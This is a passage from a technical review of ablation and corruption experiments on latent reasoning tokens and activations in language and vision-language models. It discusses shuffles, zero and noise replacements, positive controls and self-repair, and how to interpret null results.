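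These results suggest that the language model gets left-right information mainly from the contents of the visual tokens. But the language-model test was weak for Qwen2.5-VL, because its column numbers control the slowest rotations and mirroring them changes the angles only slightly. Cui and colleagues also don't rule out that the language model's own position information contributes slightly when the vision encoder's is missing.

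The mirror test is also the closest substitute for shuffling intermediate patches in a vision transformer. In a block where every patch can attend to every other, changing the position numbers is equivalent to moving the vectors, running the block, and moving the results back. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues traced the effect to the four blocks with this global attention, mostly the last. Shuffling patches after that block would therefore miss most of the encoder's use of position.

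Cui and colleagues also tried random permutations of the position codes. On questions where they could locate both objects, permutations that reversed the objects' left–right order changed more answers than permutations that kept it, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points. The answers therefore tend to follow the order in the codes. But permutations that kept the order still changed many answers, so part of the damage from a random shuffle comes from general disruption.

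A test whose only answers are left and right can't distinguish a reversal of the two from a general error, because any wrong answer is the opposite one. A benchmark with four options can, and on it the changed left–right answers in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL in most cases moved to the opposite side less often than chance would predict. With a structured change, such as mirroring the positions, we can predict the specific new answer, while with a random shuffle we can usually predict only that something will go wrong.

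### Latent tokens

There is little direct evidence on whether the order of latent reasoning tokens matters, because experimenters have mostly replaced or disturbed these tokens without rearranging them. Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, studied a chemistry model that reasons in ten latent steps. They exchanged latent sequences between molecules, averaged them, set them to zero, added noise to them and replaced them with Gaussian values. The exchanges kept each vector at its original step, and the averages and Gaussian values used separate statistics for each step. The replacements that did no harm therefore don't show whether the model needs the steps in their usual order.

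*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) disturbs Coconut's latent tokens in directions chosen with a trained classifier, which changes their content but not their order. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that one model's answers barely changed when all its latent tokens were the same vector. Order probably matters little in a model like that, though the experiment didn't test order directly.

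To shuffle Coconut's six latent tokens, an experimenter would first have to record all six in a normal run, because the model computes each one from the one before. In a second run, the experimenter would feed them back in a new order and prevent the model from replacing them with newly computed ones. The model would then add the position embedding for each new place and compute new keys and values. Rearranging the cached keys and values from the first run would be easier, but it would leave the attention outputs of the answer tokens unchanged.

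Another kind of shuffle rearranges recorded activations without putting them back into the model. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded one activation at the end of each sentence of a language model's written reasoning. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each activation from the previous one by switching between a few modes. When they shuffled the sentences, the statistical model predicted worse than a simple linear one. The activations therefore follow an ordered pattern. This control can't show whether the language model's answers depend on that order, because the language model never ran on the shuffled activations.

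### Shuffled text and shuffled reasoning

There is much more evidence on shuffled inputs than on shuffled activations. When an experimenter shuffles the words, the model computes every activation from the new order. If "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog", the vector for "man" can represent the one who bites. If the experimenter instead lets the model process the original sentence and then swaps the two vectors, the vector for "man" may still represent the one bitten. A model can therefore perform well after its vectors are shuffled even if it depends strongly on word order.

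Information about word order can survive shuffling of the input. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa language models on sentences in which every word had been moved to a new position, and found that they did almost as well as normal models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, then tested whether the activations of these models revealed which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. A simple classifier was right 80.4 percent of the time for the normal model, 71.8 percent for a model trained on shuffled words, and 50.2 percent for one trained without position embeddings.

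Part of the explanation is that the 2021 experiments shuffled words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, so the model still benefited from learning what neighbouring positions mean. Short sentences also kept some of their neighbouring word pairs by chance. On average, a random permutation of an n-word sentence preserves 1/n of these pairs, or a quarter in a four-word sentence.

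Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the effect of training on shuffled words depended on the task. It lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on two further tasks but 8.1 points on a group of tasks that relied more on context, such as deciding what a pronoun refers to.

Chen, Liao and colleagues shuffled the written reasoning of much larger models in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (May 2026). After each model solved a problem in writing, they shuffled its reasoning, gave the shuffled text back to the model, and made it answer immediately. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and CodeElo, a set of programming problems.

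| Reasoning supplied | Maths: OLMo | Maths: GPT-OSS | Maths: DeepSeek | Code: OLMo | Code: GPT-OSS | Code: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

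Chen and colleagues state that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than 0.5 points in all their domains. That is true for mathematics, but their code scores fell by 9.6, 6.9 and 2.5 points. Shuffling words also hurt code far more than mathematics, probably because a competition answer is a single whole number that usually appears somewhere in the reasoning and stays intact when words are shuffled, while a program is a long sequence that has to be in the right order.

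The mathematics results therefore show that the models can find an answer in disordered text, but not that they could have worked it out in a different order. On code, OLMo did worse with the words in the wrong order (0.3 percent) than with no reasoning at all (7.6 percent). Lost information can't explain that difference, so the disordered text must have misled the model or disrupted its output.

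Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling input tokens can substantially change a model's accuracy even when their order carries no information about the task. They placed a block of meaningless Lorem ipsum text after an image and a question, then made the model answer using only the block's activations. The block could help only if its activations had picked up information from the image and question. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, it raised accuracy by 30.8 points over a baseline without the block, but when its tokens were shuffled in the input, accuracy was 1.0 point below the baseline. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shuffling cut the gain from 8.3 to 3.1 points. In four other models, even the unshuffled text barely helped.

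The order of the Lorem ipsum text held no clue to the answer, so the shuffle must have changed what the activations picked up from the image and question. If Zhang and colleagues had instead rearranged the block's rotated keys together with their values after the model had processed the block, the answer would have drawn on the same information and the gain of 30.8 points would have remained.

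## What does it show when a corruption changes nothing?

If overwriting an activation doesn't change the output, the network may not need that activation, or the test may have been unable to reveal the need. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from latent tokens, because researchers have overwritten them in many ways and often found almost no effect.

### Latents that stand in for images

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures: ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet. Before answering, each model can produce a short block of latent tokens, typically 6 to 12, which should work like a mental image. During training, a helper image accompanies each question. It is usually a crop of the part of the picture that matters. A vision encoder or a teacher model converts the helper image into reference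 latents, and the model learns to minimise

loss on the text + γ · average distance between its own latents and the reference latents,

where γ sets the weight of the second term.

Viveiros and colleagues let each model produce its latents and then replaced them with one of the following:

- latents computed from a region of an unrelated image
- standard Gaussian noise
- zeros
- nothing, by closing the latent block as soon as it opened

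The table shows percent accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions with marked image regions. Three of the four models had trained on VisCoT. LanteRn and Monet each appear twice, once after supervised training and once after further reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Own latents | Unrelated region | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Reference latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
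| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, supervised | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, after RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, supervised | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet, after RL | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Most replacements made little difference. The exception is the supervised version of Monet, which fell from 76 to 41 percent when zeros replaced its latents. Lost information can't explain this 35-point drop, because skipping the latents altogether gave 78 percent, and an empty block contains no more information about the picture than a block of zeros does. An experimenter who had tried only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the latents were vital.

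The last column tests whether the models ignore their own latents only because those latents are poor. If so, reference latents should help. They did not beat the best uninformative replacement by more than 1 point in any model.

### Is one harmless replacement enough?

Viveiros and colleagues argue that if even one uninformative replacement preserves accuracy, the original latents were not necessary for that accuracy, however much damage other replacements do. Li and Janson's work supports this, because they prove that no total ablation does less damage than replacement with the best constant. The smallest damage found under any replacement that is independent of the input is therefore an upper limit on the damage that deletion alone must cause. For the supervised Monet, substituting latents from an unrelated region lowered accuracy by 1 point, so the limit is about 1 point even though zeros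 lowered accuracy more.

A corruption that is harmless on one set of questions can be harmful on another. On GQA, whose questions require several reasoning steps, the supervised Monet scored 70.2 percent with its own latents and 69.8 percent with latents from an unrelated region. It scored 41.7 percent with noise, 33.8 percent with zeros and 33.1 percent with the latents skipped. Skipping, which was harmless on VisCoT, was therefore the most harmful option on GQA. Without the test using unrelated regions, the other three would have led to the false conclusion that the model relied on what the latents encoded about the picture. As with the register tokens, the model needed plausible values in those positions, but not the ones for the picture at hand.

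The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that latents have "little to no causal effect" on the answer. LVR's latents do have an effect, because its accuracy often rises when they are replaced or removed. On BLINK, which tests spatial perception, LVR scored 68 percent with its own latents and between 70 and 76 percent with the replacements. On GQA, its score rose from 78.1 to 83.7 percent when the latents were absent. LVR therefore doesn't need its own latents to reach its usual scores on these tests.

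The statistical test in Viveiros and colleagues can't detect such an effect, because it only checks whether a model does better with its own latents than under every replacement. None of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark passed at the 5 percent level. How much that means depends on the number of questions in the benchmark. V*, which tests fine visual detail, has 191. Suppose a replacement changes whether the answer is right on 19 of them. To reach significance, the model would have to be right with its own latents on at least 14 of those 19, an advantage of 9 questions, or 4.7 points. The same would have to hold for all four replacements, so the test could easily miss a real benefit of 2 or 3 points. VisCoT has 3,000 questions. If a replacement affects the same share of them, an advantage of about 1 point is enough, so the null result on VisCoT is much stronger.

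### Why a null result needs a positive control

When a corruption changes nothing, the result is informative only if the test would probably have detected an effect had there been one. Suppose a test finds no effect in 95 percent of cases where the network doesn't depend on its latents. If it also detects real dependence 95 percent of the time, a null result is 19 times as likely when the network doesn't depend on its latents as when it does (0.95/0.05). If it detects real dependence only 20 percent of the time, a null result is about 1.2 times as likely (0.95/0.80), so it is almost no evidence that the network doesn't depend on them.

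In a positive control, the experimenter runs the same test on a network known to depend on the activation. Viveiros and colleagues created two positive controls by retraining LanteRn. For one, they blanked out the relevant region of each picture but still computed the reference latents from the helper image, so the latents were the only source of the missing visual information. They compared this model with one trained on full pictures and with models that had placeholder tokens in place of the latents.

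| What the model receives | Full pictures, % right | Masked pictures, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference latents | 79 | 75 |
| Latents from an unrelated region | 78 | 61 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |
| Placeholders in both training and testing | 79 | 59 |

With masked pictures, every corruption lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points, so the corruptions can reveal dependence when it exists. The placeholder row also gives an estimate of how much accuracy should fall when the information is lost, which positive controls usually lack. A model that never had the latents scored 59 percent and the corrupted model scored 59 to 61, so spoofing seems to have added little. With full pictures, the placeholder model did as well as the one with reference latents. The latents described a region that the model could already find in the picture, which explains the null result.

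In the other control, the model had to work out how one Tetris-like shape had been rotated into another, apply the same rotation to a third shape, and choose the result from four options. The helper image showed the rotation. Accuracy was 86 percent with reference latents, 30 percent with latents from an unrelated helper image, 26 percent with noise and 25 percent with zeros. Chance is 25 percent.

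This model used its latents heavily whenever they contained the rotation, but it scored only 33 percent with the latents it generated itself, which were almost the same for every question (average cosine similarity 0.98). If Viveiros and colleagues had compared only those latents with the corruptions, they would have found a difference of 3 to 8 points on 400 questions and might have concluded that the model hardly used its latents. A null result can therefore mean either that the later layers do not use an activation or that they use it but it contains nothing useful. Supplying reference latents, as in the first table, distinguishes the two cases.

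Both controls used LanteRn, retrained on different data. They show that the corruptions can detect dependence in this architecture, but not that they would do so in Monet or ILVR.

A comparison across tasks can show whether a corruption is strong enough to affect a model. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) replaced all the latent tokens of GPT-2 models trained with Coconut and recorded how often the answer changed at different points in training. On ProsQA, random vectors of the original length changed 13.9 percent of answers early in training and none at the last checkpoint they tested. In a separate model trained to give numerical answers to GSM8K problems, the same replacement changed 64.1 percent of answers early on and 87.4 percent at the end. The null result on ProsQA therefore can't mean that such noise is too mild to disturb a Coconut model.

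### Any plausible value, or this one?

*CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates corruptions that change which information the latents carry from those that disrupt the input that the answering stage expects. Its content interventions supply real latents with the wrong content, either from another problem or from one fixed sequence used for every problem. Its interface interventions supply random vectors of matched length or delete the latents.

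They applied these to three models that solve maths word problems. RoT learns latents that match the features of an image of the written solution. DLR uses codes from a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous vectors. CALR, the paper's own model, learns latents from which a separate reader must recover the answer and the solution without seeing the question. The table gives percent accuracy on 300 problems. In the last column, the model generated its latents from the question as usual but produced the answer without access to the question.

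| Model | Own latents | Another problem's | One fixed sequence | Random vectors | Deleted | Question absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| DLR | 53.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| CALR | 64.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 61.9 |

RoT resembles the invented Network A. It fails without plausible latents, but latents from a different problem work about as well as those from the problem it is solving, and swapping them left 98 percent of its answers unchanged. When Wei and colleagues used a separate decoder to turn the latents back into text, they recovered only 1 percent of the arithmetic steps in the reference solutions.

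DLR did almost equally well under all four corruptions. Yet the decoder recovered 53 percent of the solution steps from its latents, while the same decoded text matched only 13 percent of the steps in another problem's solution. The latents therefore contained information about the problem that the model didn't need for its answers. As with the registers, decoding the information didn't show that the model used it.

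The register experiment left open whether a vector of normal length in a random direction would be plausible enough. For RoT it isn't, since such vectors did as much harm as deletion. Jin and colleagues found a different pattern with CODI, a method that teaches a model to compress its written reasoning into latent tokens by imitating its own written version. In a fully trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, zeros changed 36.91 percent of the answers on ProsQA, random vectors of matched length changed 1.40 percent, and the mean changed 0.39 percent. Random vectors were therefore about as harmful as deletion in RoT but far less harmful than zeros in CODI, so no fixed ranking of corruptions from mild to severe could fit both models.

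These comparisons also make a drop in accuracy harder to interpret. *UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose latents combine written solutions with visual evidence. Its accuracy falls when zeros, noise or repeated vectors replace the latents, and the paper infers that the latents carry information. That may be right, but RoT would also fail with random vectors, even though it doesn't need problem-specific latents. Zeros and noise can disrupt a model because they are unlike the vectors it normally receives. Repetition preserves a real vector but removes the normal differences between positions, which could be enough to make a model that expects a varied sequence fail. Latents from another question would be a better test, because they keep the sequence realistic and change only what it is about. If accuracy held with those latents, the drops under the other three corruptions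 would reflect unrealistic inputs rather than the loss of information about the question.

Even a drop after such a swap doesn't measure how much the latents contribute. CALR fell to 1.4 percent with another problem's latents, but the same base model, trained to answer directly, solves 26.2 percent of these problems. CALR was never trained to answer without useful latents. The latents' contribution is probably closer to the 38 points by which CALR normally beats the directly trained model than to the 63 points it lost in the swap.

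Wei and colleagues also tested whether swapping latents would produce a specific wrong answer, a result that general disruption can't explain. They paired problems that had the same final answer but different first intermediate results, such as 4 × 6 − 5 = 19 and 3 × 10 − 11 = 19. If the model receives the second problem's intermediate result, 30, and still applies the first problem's remaining step, it should answer 30 − 5 = 25, which is wrong for both. CALR generates its latents in four blocks. When they replaced the second block with the one from the other problem and let the model regenerate the last two, it gave the predicted answer in 75 and 80 percent of cases on two sets of 120 problems. Using a block from a problem with the same intermediate result but a different final answer did no more harm than replacing the block with itself.

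The effect depended on where the experimenters intervened. When they replaced the same block only in the input to the answering stage, without regenerating the later blocks, the predicted answer appeared in 0.8 percent of cases. If they had intervened only there, they would have missed the effect.

### When other components compensate

A remove-one test can fail to detect an important component because another takes over. Suppose a main attention head adds 3 to the right answer's logit difference. A backup head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 2.5 when it doesn't. Removing the backup head alone costs 0, removing the main head alone costs 0.5, and removing both costs 3. The backup head's importance appears only as a conditional effect:

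damage from removing both − damage from removing the main head = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Choosing a better replacement value doesn't solve the problem. In the *Conditional Co-Ablation* scores reported earlier, the choice of replacement changed the AUC for finding GPT-2 small's backup heads by at most 0.15. Measuring each head's effect with other heads disabled raised the AUC by about 0.19 or more over the best of those results.

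Layer normalisation can compensate for a zeroed component even without a backup head. Suppose a residual stream of length 10 is the sum of one component's output, of length 6, and a perpendicular remainder of length 8. After the component is zeroed, normalisation divides the remainder by 8 instead of 10, which makes it 25 percent larger than it would have been. If the remainder also raises the score of the same answer, this increase offsets part of the loss. Replacing the component's output with a random vector of length 6 would keep the total length at about 10, so the remainder would not be scaled up.

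When latent tokens are corrupted, the most obvious way for a model to compensate is to use the question, which is usually still available. Jin and colleagues altered one premise in each of 405 ProsQA problems so that the right answer changed. They then swapped latent tokens between the original and altered problems at three points in training. Only 2 of 2,430 answers changed in each variant of the test.

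At the earliest of these points, when the Coconut model had answered the original problem correctly, it still gave the new right answer to the altered one in about 68 percent of cases. The model was therefore using the premise, but the exchanged latents did not carry the premise's effect. It had only two latent tokens at that stage and wrote out the rest of its reasoning with the full question in its context. As Jin and colleagues note, it could have recovered the information by another route.

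By the end of training, exchanging latents still changed almost nothing, although the model now responded differently to altered questions. It answered 96.5 percent of the original problems correctly, but followed the altered premise in only about 17 percent of those. On a matched set of 345 problems, it was right 96.8 percent of the time after changes that preserved the answer and 20.9 percent after changes that reversed it. The model had apparently learned to answer without following the required chain of premises, which only the altered questions revealed.

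One way to test for compensation is to remove the alternative source. In the table from *CALR*, removing the question from the answering stage left CALR at 61.9 percent accuracy, so its latents were nearly sufficient. DLR fell to 1 percent. If DLR could have got the answer from either its latents or the question, the latents should have kept its accuracy up. This suggests that DLR can't use its latents, not merely that it doesn't need them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because CALR's training included answering without the question, whereas removing the question may itself have disrupted DLR.

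A similar test would suit the LanteRn model trained on full pictures. Masking the relevant region only at test time, and supplying reference latents for it, would show whether the model can use the latents when the region is missing. The positive control doesn't answer this question, because its model learned to depend on latents by training on pictures that lacked the region.

### When the metric is too coarse

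An answer can stay the same while the model becomes less certain of it. When Jin and colleagues replaced the latents with noise at the last ProsQA checkpoint they tested this way, no answers changed. They also measured a margin, the log-probability of the model's chosen answer minus that of the alternative. In a group of 68 problems, noise reduced this margin by a median of 0.20, which multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen answer by e^(−0.20), or 0.82. Odds of 100 to 1 would become 82 to 1, so the answer would not change. Earlier in training, the median reduction on the same problems was 1.87, so the effect of noise had shrunk greatly by the last checkpoint but had not disappeared.

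The number of possible answers also limits how much a change rate can show. A model that loses all relevant information and guesses between two options will keep the same answer about half the time, while an open-ended numerical answer would almost always change. Jin and colleagues trained one model on GSM8K problems with two answer options and another on the usual open-ended version. At the end of training, replacing latents with those from another question changed 11.3 percent of the two-option model's answers and 93.2 percent of the open-ended model's. Because guessing changes only about half of two-option answers, the 11.3 percent corresponds to about 23 percent of answers becoming guesses, so most of the gap remains. Open-ended answers may also be more sensitive because even a small arithmetic error counts as a change.

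Average accuracy can understate how many answers a corruption changes, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. In the two-option model, zeroing the latents preserved 91.9 percent of the right answers and corrected 18.0 percent of the wrong ones. If 87 percent of answers were originally right, zeroing makes 7.0 percent of all answers wrong and corrects 2.3 percent. Accuracy falls by 4.7 points, but about 9 percent of answers change. If zeroing had corrected as many answers as it made wrong, accuracy would have stayed constant even though the latents affected many answers. NF-CoT is a more extreme case, because noise changed its programs far more than it changed their pass rate.

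The scoring procedure can also hide a corruption's effect. After reinforcement learning, Monet gives its final answer in a fixed format, but with corrupted latents it sometimes stopped before giving one. Viveiros and colleagues then added the opening words of a final answer for the model to complete, which was reasonable because they wanted to know whether it could still find the right option. But the nearly constant scores for this version of Monet don't show that its behaviour was unchanged, because the unfinished responses were completed with this help before they were scored.

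Attention can also change without lowering accuracy. In the same version of Monet, 1.9 percent of the attention from the text immediately after the latent block went to the model's own latents, compared with 7.1 percent when zeros replaced them. Yet accuracy on VisCoT was 2 points higher with zeros. A large internal change doesn't by itself show that the model needed the original value.

### When the corruption is too weak

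A corruption can leave accuracy almost unchanged because the corrupted activation occurs on few inputs. ILVR scored 83.9 percent on GQA with its own latents and under all four interventions, but it produced latents for only 1.1 percent of the questions, so the interventions could have changed accuracy by at most 1.1 points. LanteRn's supervised version produced latents for 31.9 percent of the questions on BabyVision, another visual benchmark. There, a 10-point effect on the questions with latents would appear as a 3.2-point effect overall. Measuring the effect only on inputs where the activation occurs avoids this dilution.

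A corruption can also have little effect because it overwrites too few positions. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) zeroed one of six latent steps at a time in Coconut and CODI models and let the model recompute the later ones. This usually changed fewer than 10 percent of answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, the share reached 10 to 20 percent or more in several models. In the open-ended Coconut model described above, replacing all the latents with noise changed 87.4 percent of answers. The models and replacements differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a small effect from each step doesn't imply a small effect from all of them together.

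Li and colleagues offer two reasons why a single step may seem unimportant. When they stopped the latent reasoning early and asked for the answer, many CommonsenseQA questions were already solvable after the first few steps. Disturbing a later step may do little because the answer is already available. They also measured how zeroing one step changed the answer probabilities at each later step. The influence passed mainly from one step to the next in written reasoning, but often skipped steps in latent reasoning. In Coconut, it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. Corrupting a middle step can miss such a path.

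They chose zeroing because it was simple and consistent across models, but it is a risky basis for comparing Coconut with CODI. In the Llama version of CODI, replacing activations with zeros had a very different effect from replacing them with the mean, which suggests that some models react to zeros as such. In the single-step tests, zeroing generally changed more of Coconut's answers than CODI's. This could mean that Coconut relies more on individual steps or tolerates a zero vector less well. Repeating the comparison with step-specific means would help show which explanation is right.

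Mild additive noise and shuffles of nearly identical vectors can also be too weak, as earlier examples showed. Replacing all the latents with those of an unrelated input, however, removes the information they held about the current input, even if the two sets of vectors are nearly the same. If the answers stay right, the model didn't need whatever differed between the two sets, but the result doesn't show how it would respond to latents with richer content. RoT's latents contained almost no recoverable reasoning, so exchanging them between problems tested only whether the model needed the little that distinguished them. LanteRn's accuracy on the Tetris-like task rose from 33 to 86 percent with reference latents, a gain that a replacement test can miss.
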